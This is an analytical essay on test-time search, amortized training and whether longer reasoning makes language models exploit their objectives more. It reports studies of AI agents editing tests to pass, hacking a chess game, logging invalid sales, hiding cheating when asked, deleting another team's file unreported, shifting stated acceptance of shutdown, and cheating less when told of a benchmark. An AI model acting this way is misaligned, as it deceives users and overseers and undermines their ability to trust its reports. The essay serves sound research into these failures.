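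In a majority vote, the model answers many times and the system returns the most common answer. If the right answer comes up 60% of the time and a single wrong answer the other 40%, a vote among 25 answers picks the right one 85% of the time. If the percentages are reversed, it picks the right one only 15% of the time. Voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer, so it won't select a rare answer that a scorer overrates. It can still help a lot. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 77.9% on a well-known high school mathematics competition when it answered each problem once and 86.7% with voting.

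A selector that rates complete answers turns the same samples into best-of-N. Teams of agents may or may not select answers this way. If 20 agents write different parts of a program, there are no competing versions to compare. If all 20 write the whole program and a lead agent keeps the best version, the team has run best-of-20 and applied about 2.0 nats of optimization pressure.

Choosing at every stage builds up selection pressure much faster than choosing once among complete answers. A team that keeps the best of four drafts at each of ten stages produces only 40 drafts, but the selection pressure adds up to 6.4 nats, as much as choosing the best of about 1,600 complete answers. The number of samples can therefore badly understate how strongly a staged process selects.

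### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek gives an unusually full account of its methods. In training, its system generates a group of answers to each question, gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training then makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, each correct answer gets an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This comparison of scored options happens only during training. When someone uses the finished model, it writes one chain of thought and one answer.

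The company also tried scoring individual reasoning steps and searching over them, but dropped both ideas early. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project's history, lists the problems with step scorers. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to judge whether an unfinished argument is correct. A learned step scorer is also vulnerable to reward hacking and needs regular retraining.

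Tree search failed for different reasons. A language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves, and when the researchers limited the branches, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also couldn't train a value model good enough to guide the search, so they couldn't get AlphaZero's loop of search and learning to work. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that tree search can improve answers when a good value model already exists. These were early attempts by one team, and they are stronger evidence about the difficulty of scoring half-finished reasoning than about search in general.

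Google DeepMind has described two systems that clearly search. AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A network proposes steps, a tree search explores them, and only a complete proof that Lean accepts counts as a success. In 2024, alongside a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though it took up to three days on some problems. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, has language models propose changes to a program, runs each new version through automatic tests, and builds on those that score well. One of its discoveries is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method from 1969.

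A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard by writing ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limit. It used a mode called Deep Think, in which, according to Google, the model explores many ideas in parallel and may revise or combine them before it answers. Google's description leaves out how the system chooses between ideas. The system could use best-of-N, take a vote, or have the model read its own drafts and write a new one. These methods put very different amounts of pressure on a scorer.

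Recent announcements are no more specific. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. But a model may need fewer tokens because it abandons bad options sooner or because it no longer considers alternatives. Since many companies show only summaries of their models' reasoning, outsiders usually can't count the options a model considered.

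### The case for more search

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models. Over the same few months, developers increased the computing used for answers, did more reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning, so we can't tell from the timing which of these changes sped up progress.

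The fourth measure, from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. Alternatively, part of the gain on the other measures may depend on having many attempts with feedback, and that part would be a gain from search.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured more directly what agents achieve with a larger budget. It asked them to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds, proposed changes, ran experiments and kept what seemed to work. This is explicit search, with measured training time as the score. METR estimates, very roughly, that each 1% improvement takes people $2,500 of labour.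 The best agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements and were cheaper than people at small budgets, but their returns diminished. METR spent over $10,000 on the runs, but the point beyond which people were better value came at $3,000 or less.

The timings were also noisy, so the agents' best times so far overstated their progress, an example of the optimizer's curse. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to be improving the program, but their final versions were no faster than the original when METR timed them again. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, and each timing has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, the best will look about 0.75 seconds faster, or almost 1%. Repeated timing fixes this kind of error, so it is one of the easier ones to manage.

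Search has the clearest advantage when answers can be checked exactly. A system that proves a theorem once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of succeeding within 10,000 attempts and a 99% chance within 50,000. Wrong proofs waste computing but do no other harm, because the checker rejects them. Developers will also have more computing for such searches. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole.

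### The case for amortization

Every successful search also produces an example to train on. AlphaZero's policy learned from its own tree search, and developers can train language models the same way when they can check the answers. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts tree search inside reinforcement learning, a combination DeepSeek had struggled with. For each training problem, it builds a tree with the question at the root and solution steps as branches, then extracts complete lines of reasoning. This search happens during training, before any user asks the model a question.

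Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how often the same kind of question comes up. Let a search cost $c_s$ per question, a trained policy $c_p$, and the extra training $T$. Training pays for itself once the number of questions exceeds

$$n = \frac{T}{c_s - c_p}.$$

Suppose a search draws 100 samples per question at 10 cents each, a trained policy needs only one sample, and training the policy costs $1 million. The training pays for itself after about 101,000 questions. A company that gets that many similar tax questions in a day has a strong reason to amortize the search. A mathematician who wants to settle one conjecture has much less reason to, because the proof only has to be found once.

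If this is right, AI systems will search mostly on new and difficult problems, and training will gradually replace search on problems that become routine. As systems move on to new problems, they might search as much as ever overall while searching less and less on any given task.

### Why falling costs don't isolate amortization

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

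The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), gives Epoch's figure for this early decline as 66% per quarter, or about 75-fold a year. This could happen because developers first reach new scores by heavy search and then train the results into cheaper models, or because a company with the only model that can do something can charge a lot for it until competitors catch up. The article also reports Epoch's warnings that developers may have trained some models for the benchmarks and that three years of data aren't enough to establish every trend.

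*The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove some of these other influences by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. It found that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. This smaller figure still covers every kind of algorithmic improvement, including better training data and more efficient network designs, so amortized search can account for only part of it.

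A single pair of models shows how misleading cost can be. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. One might conclude that the newer model had learned to answer without so much reasoning. But OpenAI also charges far less for its tokens:

| Price per million tokens | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
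|---|---|---|
| New input | $10 | $2 |
| Cached input | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Output | $50 | $10 |

Sol's tokens cost between a tenth and a fifth as much as Astra's, so the 15% figure is possible even if Sol used exactly as many tokens as Astra. Sol also scored 3 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on agentic coding, largely because it left out key facts when answering questions about code.

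Cost and token use have not changed together in other releases either. According to Artificial Analysis' report on GPT-6.1 Sol (2026), the model cost 31% less per task than its predecessor but used roughly 10 to 30% more output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that for coding, GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol at about the same cost.

Cheaper answers also make search cheaper. If the cost per answer falls 13-fold, a user who could afford to pick the best of 10 answers can pick the best of 130 on the same budget. This raises the pressure on the scorer from 1.4 to 3.9 nats. Falling costs could therefore lead to more search, even though they look like evidence for amortization.

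### What pretraining loss leaves out

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. Of the available figures, it comes closest to measuring amortized skill, because the model predicts each word without writing out any reasoning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year, but since early 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

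The cause of the models' improvement is disputed. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. The models did become better predictors, but that doesn't show that they rely less on search, because a better predictor also proposes better options, which makes searching among them more useful.

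Pretraining loss also fails to capture most of the gains from teaching models to reason in writing. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss, though GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from the published data that almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models.

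In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, gives pretraining more of the credit and describes the other methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence it produces. The two views are compatible if reinforcement learning teaches a model to make better use of what it already knows. METR researchers have suggested something similar, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They hypothesize that models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and that this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. Such a skill complicates both views, since a model learns it in training but benefits from it only when it computes more at answer time.

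A better test would compare language models with and without search, as researchers can do with chess programs by switching off the tree search. They could give an old model and its successor the same problems, once with a single short answer and once with 100 attempts and an exact checker. If the successor's first answers solve everything its predecessor solved in 100 attempts, and its own 100 attempts solve little more, then training would have made the old search unnecessary on those problems, and new search would add little. If the successor's 100 attempts also solve many new problems, search still helps, but on harder problems than before.

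### Why the scorer matters more than the amount of search

Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability $p$, and is wrong but passes the check with probability $f$. A system that keeps trying until something passes will return a wrong answer with probability

$$\frac{f}{p+f}.$$

Under the formula, the share of accepted answers that are wrong doesn't depend on how many attempts the system makes, but it depends heavily on how hard the problem is. If 1% of attempts are correct and 0.01% fool the checker, about 1% of accepted answers are wrong. If the problem is so hard that only 0.001% of attempts are correct, and the same 0.01% fool the checker, about 91% of accepted answers are wrong. A checker can therefore look reliable on ordinary problems and fail on those that need a long search.

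Proof checkers such as Lean keep $f$ extremely low because a small program verifies every step by fixed rules. The remaining weakness is usually the statement being proved. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean and accidentally includes contradictory assumptions, the statement becomes easy to prove, and a search is likely to find a proof from the contradiction before any interesting one. Mathematicians can guard against this by reading the statement, which is much shorter than the proof. Tests for code are weaker because they cover only some of the inputs a program may receive.

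Learned reward models are more exposed to error than fixed rules, so DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward answers in mathematics and code. It warned that a policy finds more ways to exploit a learned reward model as training goes on. For tasks such as writing, where it had no reliable rule, it relied on examples that people had written or labelled and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

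A model that judges its own answers may also share the mistake that produced them. If it has learned a false lemma, it may use the lemma in a proof and then accept the proof when it checks its work. Drawing 100 samples doesn't help much if most of them use the same lemma, and a team of agents running on the same model has the same problem. A different model can catch the error only if it hasn't learned the lemma too.

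Reliable scorers exist for only some kinds of work, and AI seems to perform better on those. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Epoch AI found something similar when it gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index of capabilities. The lack of reliable scorers may not fully explain the gap, since open-ended work also tends to require context that a model lacks.

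More computing at answer time will probably lead to more search in mathematics, programming and other fields with dependable checks, at least on problems too new for the model to have learned to solve in training. On open-ended work, choosing the highest-scoring answer from more samples soon starts to favor answers that the scorer overrates. Developers therefore gain less from searching widely, and more of the optimization pressure will probably come from training against learned judgments. A developer might still search hard with a poor scorer, because the scores would keep rising and the developer may have no better measure of quality that would reveal the problem.

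## Whether deployed systems that reason longer exploit their objectives more

When an AI agent edits a test file so that its broken program passes, it exploits a flaw in the task's scoring. Such behaviour is common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on hacking tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

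The worry about fragile values concerns a different failure, in which a system that searches by its own learned values might find a plan that those values rate very highly but its designers would reject. The courier who loves main roads would fail this way if he drove 40 miles of them to deliver a parcel next door. He wouldn't be gaming anyone's score, and he would lose his bonus for early delivery.

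If training has taught an agent to value high scores for their own sake, it acts on its own values when it games the score. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face seemed mostly interested in how their evaluation would score them. But an agent can also cheat from habit, or because it read its instructions loosely, so how often it cheats doesn't show what it values.

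### Training and reasoning length change together

Comparisons between models are weak evidence about the effect of longer reasoning. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports results from a well-known Palisade Research test in which models had to beat a chess engine too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36%. The two models were trained differently, which alone could explain the gap.

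*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studies training and reasoning effort separately. It uses eight settings in which a model can score well in a way nobody intended. In one, the model must summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty, and the scoring program checks only the format of the answers. A model games the score if it invents a summary for the empty file and doesn't mention that the article is missing. In another setting, a sales agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale.

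One comparison covered four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed the score more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. A model that cheated 10% of the time before this training would cheat about 40% of the time on code and 14% elsewhere. The training had included a lot of code, so the models may have learned particular ways of cheating and repeated them.

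In three of the pairs, however, only the second model was a reasoning model, so the increase combines the effects of training and longer reasoning. In the fourth pair, both models wrote out their reasoning, and the increase was the smallest, at 32%. That pair comes closest to isolating the effect of training, but it probably understates that effect because the first model had already learned from the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. Some of the weaker models also couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

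### One model at several effort settings

The cleaner test keeps the model fixed and varies how much it can reason. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at low and high effort. They set limits of 2,480 and 16,000 reasoning tokens for three of the models and used the developers' own effort settings for the other three.

All six models gamed the scores more often at high effort. If effort made no difference, six independent models would all show an increase only once in 64 tries. But these models faced the same eight settings, so they aren't fully independent, and the error bars overlapped for three of them. The effect was largest in OpenAI's models. Each model gamed the scores less with more effort in at least one setting. In the sales setting, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged invalid sales more often with more reasoning, while the two Claude models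 did so less often.

The Claude models gamed the scores at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any other setting. In these models, a little reasoning reduced the gaming, and a lot of reasoning brought some of it back.

Effort settings are also a crude way to change how much a model reasons. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that moving from low to high effort hardly changed the length of reasoning on arithmetic problems and changed it only modestly on logic problems. According to *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reasoned on none of a set of forced-choice questions at its lowest settings and on only about a fifth of them at the highest. If extra reasoning raised cheating by 10 percentage points, but a higher setting produced extra reasoning in only a fifth of cases, the measured difference would be 2 points. Extra reasoning could therefore have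 a stronger effect than the weak one measured in the eight settings.

A higher effort setting may also change what a model does instead of making it search harder for a high score. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that coding agents used different strategies at different settings. In one DNA-editing task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement. The task's checker rejected that output but accepted the model's low-effort output.

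In a game of hidden roles, *Lies We Can See* (2026) had GPT-5-mini play an impostor who wins by eliminating the other players. High reasoning effort cut its win rate from 58% to 21%, because it kept waiting to attack until nobody could see, and the other players finished their missions first. The high-effort figure comes from only 24 matches, but the result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that more reasoning always makes a model pursue its goal more effectively.

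### Cheating after honest attempts fail

In real coding work, long runs and cheating often occur together because hard problems cause both. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes agents that usually begin with an honest attempt. When that stalls, some search the project's history for the official fix and, if they don't find it there, the rest of the file system. Cheating was rare on easy problems, and more of the models tried it on harder ones.

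This fits the earlier formula $f/(p+f)$ for an agent that keeps trying until something passes. Such an agent may pursue a passing score only in order to finish. On hacking tasks, however, *Every Model Cheats* (2026) found that the timing varied, with cheating starting anywhere from the first steps to the last quarter of a session. It also found no consistent relationship between how many tasks a model solved and how often it tried to cheat.

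In the same experiment, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating when the instructions didn't warn against it. A standard warning reduced this to 14.7% and a severe one to 5.9%, while the average share of tasks solved rose from 26.1% to about 35%. An agent that cared only about its score would have no reason to obey a warning unless it expected enforcement. The result therefore fits a loosely controlled habit better than single-minded pursuit of the score, although an agent might well take a severe warning as a sign that someone is checking.

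Factors other than the amount of reasoning also affect how often a system exploits its objective. *Breaking Bad* (2026) studied an agent that cheated in 97% of runs on a coding task. Steering the agent away from a direction in its activations associated with a task going badly reduced cheating to 39%. Changing the activations randomly had no effect, but steering with an unrelated emotion, nostalgia, reduced cheating to 83%, so a small part of the fall to 39% may not be specific to the direction associated with a task going badly.

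Agents can also pick up cheating from one another, and an agent that copies an accepted cheat doesn't have to search for one. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents were given a record of earlier accepted solutions before working on a problem. When the record contained a cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% when the record was empty.

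### Longer reasoning and stated preferences

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, come nearer to measuring what models value, though most of their study concerns plain mistakes. They set tasks that looked easy but contained distractions. One task was to count an apple and an orange in a text full of irrelevant probabilities. They varied the length of reasoning by asking for a certain amount of it (the controlled version) or by collecting five answers to each question and sorting them by length (the natural version).

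With controlled reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85 and 90% as it reasoned longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Without example data, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress as it reasoned longer. Showing it a few real students with their grades largely corrected this.

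The researchers also gave the models 15 sets of questions on attitudes relevant to safety. One set was about being switched off, for example whether the model is okay with its developers unplugging it in favour of a better assistant. The share of answers accepting being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 as its reasoning grew longer, rose from 72% to 76% for o3, and stayed at 71 to 72% for DeepSeek R1. The researchers chose to focus on this set because its pattern was clear, while results on most of the others were flat or noisy, so chance may have exaggerated the pattern.

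Even if Sonnet 4's change is taken at face value, it is a shift between two answers given in the question, not a search through plans for the one that best preserves the model. Sonnet 4's responses also often included doubts about whether the preference it expressed was real.

Stated attitudes may not predict behaviour either. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) asked five models whether they would take shortcuts in various dilemmas, then gave them coding tasks they couldn't complete honestly. Across 15 combinations of model and level of pressure, the correlation between their answers and how often they cheated was 0.30, which could easily be due to chance.

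These experiments on reasoning length don't directly test the worry about fragile values. A direct test would have a model propose many plans for an open-ended goal and choose among them by its own judgment, while people independently rated its choices. If people's ratings fell as the model considered more plans, its values would be failing under its own search.

### Consistent errors and erratic ones

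If longer reasoning makes a model pursue a wrong goal more effectively, its errors should become more consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same question at least 30 times. They split the error into *bias*, which is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance*, which is how much the answers differ from one another.

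Suppose a question has four options. Let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, $a$ the same kind of list for the answer the model gives on one attempt, and $\bar a$ its average over attempts. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a-y\|^2 = \underbrace{\|\bar a-y\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|a-\bar a\|^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

*Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error.

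| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Right 40% of the time, one wrong answer 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Right 40% of the time, three wrong answers 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

The models in the last two rows are equally accurate, but the errors in the last row are less like those of a system that consistently pursues the wrong aim. Hägele and colleagues used a version of this split based on KL divergence for their main results, and the squared version led to similar conclusions.

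Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took more reasoning. Because hard questions take more reasoning, they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

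This still doesn't show that reasoning longer causes erratic errors, because an attempt may run long when the model has become confused. When the researchers allowed more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. They think larger budgets may help models backtrack and correct themselves. The experimental evidence therefore points weakly in the opposite direction from the paper's headline result.

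In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks got closer to the right point on average, but a growing share of their remaining error came from erratic movement. They seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it steadily.

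This is some evidence that future systems won't be single-minded planners, but it has two gaps. First, nearly all the tasks had a correct answer and a sound score, so the models had little chance to exploit a flaw. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate when developers train capable models on a badly specified goal. Second, a search for high scores can also produce erratic results. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the answer best-of-N selected involved a tornado at one sample size and a pothole at another. Such a search could look incoherent on a measure of how much answers vary, even though it always selects for the same thing.

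### Deliberation that rejects a bad plan

Longer reasoning also gives a model time to notice problems with its first idea. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the manager would cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models either chose at once or first reasoned for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

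The models recommended the honest option in about 80% of cases when they answered immediately. Reasoning made them more likely to recommend it in several model families, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. The dilemmas were invented and had only two options, so the study doesn't test whether models game a score or search over plans. It does show that reasoning can strengthen a value the developers wanted.

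The text of the reasoning doesn't fully explain how. Another model read the reasoning up to the point where it revealed the decision and tried to predict the choice. It was right about 97% of the time when the choice was honest and about 53%, no better than guessing, when it was deceptive. Yuan and colleagues argue that deceptive answers are unstable, because rewording the question, sampling a new answer or adding noise to the activations reversed them much more often than honest ones.

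Resampling alone would produce some of that asymmetry. If a model answers honestly 80% of the time regardless of its previous answer, resampling will reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and 20% of its honest ones. But the overall rate of honesty would stay at 80%, so resampling can't explain why reasoning raised it.

The mixed results on effort make more sense if reasoning does two things at once. Let $n$ be the probability that a model notices a way to cheat, and $r$ the probability that it rejects the idea once it has noticed. It then cheats with probability

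$$n(1-r).$$

Suppose that at low effort a model notices the exploit in 20% of runs and rejects it in a quarter of those, so it cheats in 15% of all runs. At high effort it notices the exploit in 60% of runs. If it rejects the exploit in half of those, it cheats in 30% of all runs, and if it rejects it in four-fifths of them, it cheats in 12%.

This suggests a way to separate the two effects. In two of the eight settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the prompt identifies the bad answer that will score well, so more effort can change only how often the model rejects that exploit. In the setting with the missing article, more effort can also help the model discover that the scoring program checks only the format.

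### The spread among current models

Developers can apparently train models to reject most exploits. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
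| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

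Astra and Fable are among the most capable models available, and they cheat the least of the models in this table. Something else must therefore outweigh any increase in exploitation that comes from greater capability. Training is the obvious candidate, since developers choose which behaviour to reward and how carefully to remove flaws from their training tasks.

Capability could still account for part of the spread, because a model that can do a task honestly has less need to cheat. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less on coding problems as they became more capable, but couldn't rule out that the cheating had moved to harder problems. A more capable model may also be better at telling when it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that telling Fable 5.2 its task was part of a benchmark reduced its cheating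 in one environment from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced its predecessor's cheating only from 57% to 53%.

The rates also depend on what counts as cheating in the test. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to show its own ability at chess, and it secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. When the instructions linked to a definition of "your own ability" as what one can work out for oneself, the model used the engine in none of five games.

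The tracker can't show whether search caused any of this cheating, because its models differ in size, training and reasoning habits, and it doesn't measure how many plans each agent considered. Gemini 3.8 Flash might cheat so often because it takes the first shortcut it generates, and Astra might compare many plans and discard the dishonest ones. Researchers could help distinguish these possibilities by running each model on the same scenarios at several effort settings and counting the plans it considers.
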